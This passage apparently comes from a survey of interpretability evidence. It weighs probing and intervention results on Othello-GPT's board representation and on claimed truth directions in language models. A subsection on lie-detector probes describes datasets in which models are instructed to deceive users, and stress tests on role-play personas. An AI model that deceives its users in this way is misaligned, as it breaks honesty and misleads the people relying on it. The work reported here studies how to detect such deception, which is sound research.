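| Different worked examples for factual questions | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded instructions | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On familiar prices, the probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907). Knowing the mechanism gave an advantage only when the inputs changed. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten tests and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Knowing just the variable's location also helped. In the test with foreign names, moving the probe there from the last word raised its score from 0.607 to 0.806.

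On longer prompts in the instruction task, confidence did better than the method (0.931 against 0.860). In the currency test, the method's result depended on how Huang and colleagues measured agreement. It was only 0.624 when they compared the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of the answers themselves.

Maps that perform equally well under interventions can differ in how well they predict the model's mistakes. In general, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy predicted mistakes better, but the relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. Some early-layer variables passed nearly every intervention but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between equally accurate variables by how well they predict the model's behaviour.

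Their maps were all rotations, though. A more flexible map could pass this test just by working out the correct answer itself, because comparing that answer with the model's would reveal every mistake. A better test is to predict which wrong answer the model will give. If a feature stores the carry and its value is wrongly 0 for 27 + 64, the model should answer 81, whereas a map that only works out the correct answer would give 91.

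## Two claims judged from start to finish: board states and truth

Researchers have applied most of the tests described so far to two claims. One is that a small network trained on lists of Othello moves represents the board. The other is that language models represent whether a statement is true. The evidence for the board claim is much stronger, largely because a short program can work out the correct board for any list of moves, while no such program exists for truth.

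### Reading a board from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, and the data contained no description of the rules or the board.

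The network's top choice of move was illegal in only 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without one of Othello's four possible first moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The claim is that the network's activations represent the state of each of the 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained linear probes and small MLPs to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

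| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe easily passes the untrained-network control. But the linear probe did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a non-linear form.

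Any probe in the table could get part of its score just by detecting which squares are occupied. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, since a square fills up when someone plays there and never empties. By Aaronson's test, decoding occupancy is therefore no evidence of computation. About 47% of the squares are occupied. A probe that read occupancy perfectly and guessed the colours would be wrong on half of those, or about 24% of all squares, which is close to all three linear results. The linear probes had apparently learned which squares were occupied and very little about the colours.

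### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares in new games. A linear probe for black, white and empty never got above 75.0%.

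The new labels helped because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Converting between the two sets of labels is therefore the same kind of problem as "exactly one switch is on", which no weighted sum can solve. A network could have one direction that perfectly encodes whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" and another that perfectly encodes whose turn it is, and a linear probe for "black" would still fail.

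This relabelling uses only one bit of information per position, whose turn it is, and applies it to all 64 squares alike. Working out who owns the disc on a particular square takes the whole history of captures. The relabelling supplies none of that history, so the network still does the computation. This answers the suspicion that the investigators redefined the concept until it fitted.

Attention heads also provide positive evidence that the labels describe the network. Nanda and colleagues found some that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. The labels also suit the task, because the network has to predict moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour.

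Nanda and colleagues are more cautious about what counts as linear in general. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and they suggest that which concept is more natural may depend on the observer. Probe accuracy alone can't settle the choice, but an investigator can also ask which quantity later layers respond to, and interventions answer that question for Othello.

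One control is weaker than it looks. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was right only 34–37% of the time. Guessing each square's most common state at each turn is right 61.8% of the time, and a well-fitted probe should at least match that, so the low figure probably reflects how they fitted the probe. A better control would be useful because *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear readout works even for a trained network with a single layer.

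Later work made the readout smaller. Reading 64 squares with three possible states each takes 192 directions, or 98,304 weights. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead learned one vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared map that combines them. This took 56,582 weights and was still 99% accurate. They also recovered the directions of the ordinary linear probes from the smaller map. As with a short decryption key, a readout with fewer free choices and almost the same accuracy is stronger evidence.

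### Editing the board

To find out whether it uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations in 1,000 positions until their probe reported a different disc on one square. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the network's *N* most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move on the list pushes out a legal one and counts as two errors, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

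They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards make the test harder, because the network had never encountered them in training and the rules of Othello still determine exactly which moves are legal. The activations for such boards are unlike any that occur naturally, which in most tests would be a reason for suspicion.

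Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Errors averaged 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

These edits are much better evidence than the false carry feature in Llama, because the Othello probes learned only from boards, not from the answers the edits were supposed to produce. The directions they found still changed the predicted moves as the rules require. However, the investigators chose how strong to make the edits. In the most recent version, Lee and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test position, so their near-zero error counts partly reflect that selection.

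### One board or many local rules?

Othello-GPT can't track the board the way a programmer would, by writing down the starting position and updating it after every move. As Nanda and colleagues note, one update per layer would take as many layers as moves, but a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers.

Instead, the model seems to use something more like a large collection of local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron found in earlier work that follows one such rule. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. To look for more, they fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the board state and the latest move. In layer 5, trees with at most four successive questions explained over 70% of the variance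 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

A square can be a legal move because of a line of discs in one direction or in another. Singh and colleagues also tested the rules by switching off the neurons whose rules mentioned one particular line. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made it legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different line did. The effect is specific but incomplete, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

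These findings are compatible with the board claim. Many of the rules take the states of squares as inputs, and others change those states, so the network still needs something like a board. The findings do count against the more ambitious claim that the network applies one general procedure everywhere.

The network can also find legal moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, when few squares are empty, simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without an edit. Performance declines somewhat towards the end. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives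 to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

Two papers suggest that the board claim generalises across game variants and models. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on two games at once, ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions then had a similarity of only 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the best rotation. Random directions rotated in the same way reached 0.68, so rotation alone can produce a high similarity, but the real match is clearly better. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) also found the board layout in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy.

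The training games matter a great deal. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network trained on championship games didn't treat identical boards as the same state. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. The claim therefore applies to particular networks, not to every network that plays Othello.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a small sample of labelled games. A network that organises what it learns around the board should give the same label to two games that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. Vafa and colleagues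 also fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so they suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

This is good evidence that the board doesn't guide what the network learns next. It is weaker evidence about how the network chooses moves, because a random label depends on all 64 squares together, and a code that makes each square easy to read doesn't make such a label easy to learn.

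The board can be decoded from the network trained on random games, and the network uses it, although not for everything. Whether the claim about its algorithm holds depends on the level of detail. The claim that the network works out the board and then finds the legal moves predicts the results of edits very well, with exceptions late in the game. The more detailed claim that it updates the board one move at a time with a general rule is almost certainly false.

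### Searching for truth without labels

One way to look for a direction that shows what a language model represents as true is to train a probe on human labels, but people make mistakes and can't label questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels in training.

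CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the words themselves don't separate the two groups. A linear probe then gives the texts probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises the average of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

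The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that outputs 50% every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards "yes" or "no", were right 67.2% of the time, and a linear probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Adding a series of wrong answers to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The direction CCS found was evidently not just a copy of the answer the model was about to give.

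### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Burns and colleagues argued that few properties other than truth would satisfy the two consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. One such property is having an even number of letters. Setting *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that have it, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for the others, makes both terms zero for every question. Newman's objection applies here too, because the conditions restrict the form of the answers but not what they are about.

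The theorem doesn't determine which property a linear probe will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using the language model Chinchilla 70B. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Many of the CCS probes then identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance.

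In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the correct answer. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the text to be classified. In earlier examples in the prompt, she classified texts correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

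The models may still represent truth. With ordinary prompts, the same methods classified the reviews well, and plots of the activations showed both the added words and the sentiment. The experiments show that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent, so its success can't justify the label "truth".

### What else a truth direction might track

Labels rule out unrelated concepts such as bananas and sheds, but other concepts agree with truth on almost any convenient set of examples. A language model learns to predict text by many writers, so tracking what each of them would say should help it. The invented examples below distinguish four candidate concepts.

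| Statement and context | True | Most people would agree | The speaker would agree | True without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an atlas | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is not in France", in a quiz | no | no | no | yes |
| "Bats are blind", in casual conversation | no | yes | yes | no |
| "The Earth is flat", from a character who believes it | no | no | yes | no |

A probe trained only on statements like the first, and on simple falsehoods such as "Paris is in Japan", could be tracking any of the four.

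Levinstein and Herrmann found that this happens in practice, when probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traced the failure through the layers. Probes trained on the simplest factual statements were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, so they were apparently tracking the last column of the table. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but an investigator who chose a layer by its accuracy on simple statements could easily have picked an earlier one, where the label was wrong.

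More capable models may make this mistake less likely. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more alike as models improve, though that doesn't help with the other columns.

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what most people would say, and this alternative is the hardest to rule out. Human labels differ from it only where the labellers know better than most people, and a probe's training set is least likely to contain those cases. Questions based on common misconceptions can help test for it. Farquhar and colleagues tried such questions and found that CCS and similar methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret the question literally. If a method were detecting what the model knows, that instruction shouldn't matter.

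### Probes for lies

Someone who sincerely says that bats are blind is wrong but isn't lying, so a lie detector has to compare a statement with what the speaker believes. Training examples that isolate this comparison are hard to find.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a typical design using the Liars' Bench dataset. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This definition is sensible, but it means that every lie in the training data follows an instruction to deceive. The probe reads the average activation over the reply, which can carry information from the instruction, so the probe might learn only to recognise the instruction.

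The remedy is to test the probe on lies that arise in other ways. The study does this with three other settings from the same dataset, though only one of its four models, Llama, has data for all three. A probe that succeeds on instructed lies but fails on the others should have a narrower label.

Role-play is another useful test. When a model plays a character who insists that the Earth is flat, the statement is false, but the model isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes on personas that contradict the facts. The probes differ mainly in their training examples, which determine how well each one separates the intended concept from others that happen to accompany it. According to the study, some probes presented as deception detectors were effectively trained as lie detectors.

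### Four standards for belief

To decide whether a direction is enough like a belief to deserve the name, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the values decoded from it are mostly correct, at least on subjects where we have reason to think the model is well informed.
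- **Coherence:** the values fit together logically, so that, for instance, a statement and its negation aren't both probable.
- **Uniformity:** the same readout works across subjects and kinds of sentence.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' objection that a system trained only to predict words can't have beliefs. They say it confuses what a system is trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps. Whether language models also track the truth is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

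The evidence so far does not fully meet the standards. CCS trains its probe to be coherent about negation, so that coherence is no evidence for the probe's label. An independent check would test whether the probe ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The failures on negated statements are failures of uniformity. As for use, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that moving activations along a truth direction could make a language model treat false statements as true, and vice versa. But a direction for "most people would agree" could have the same effect.

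A representation of common opinion could do well on all four standards. Common opinion is right about most things, is fairly coherent, and covers every subject, and a model needs it to predict what people write. Only inaccuracy on questions that most people get wrong would count against it. Alice's opinions are easier to exclude, because a representation of them should be inaccurate wherever she is wrong and irrelevant in texts that don't mention her.

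A linear probe can decode the truth of simple statements if the investigator picks a suitable layer. There is some evidence that models use such directions, but none that the directions represent truth rather than one of its rivals. The strongest claim would be that a model stores its own belief, compares it with what it is about to write and then decides whether to be honest. Nobody has yet specified that algorithm precisely enough to test it with an interchange intervention.

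| Test | Othello board | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Readout cost | Linear, and 99.6% accurate once the labels are "mine" and "yours" | Linear, and nearly perfect on simple facts |
| Controls | Non-linear probe error of 1.7%, against 25.4% for random weights | CCS beats the models' own answers by 4 points, but arbitrary properties also satisfy its conditions |
| Label | A program gives the correct board | People supply the labels, and several rival concepts fit them |
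| Intervention | Edits produce the moves the rules predict | Edits can change judgements of truth, but rivals predict this too |
| Spurious routes | Occupancy is readable from the moves, but ownership is not so easy | Added words, a character's opinion, instructions to deceive |
| Generalisation | Works on impossible boards and under other rules, but poorly after championship training | Fails on negation in early layers and can fail on role-play |
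| Decodable? | Yes | Yes, for simple statements |
| Used? | Yes, alongside other routes | Probably, but perhaps under the wrong name |
| Variable in an algorithm? | Yes in outline, but not as a move-by-move update | Not shown |
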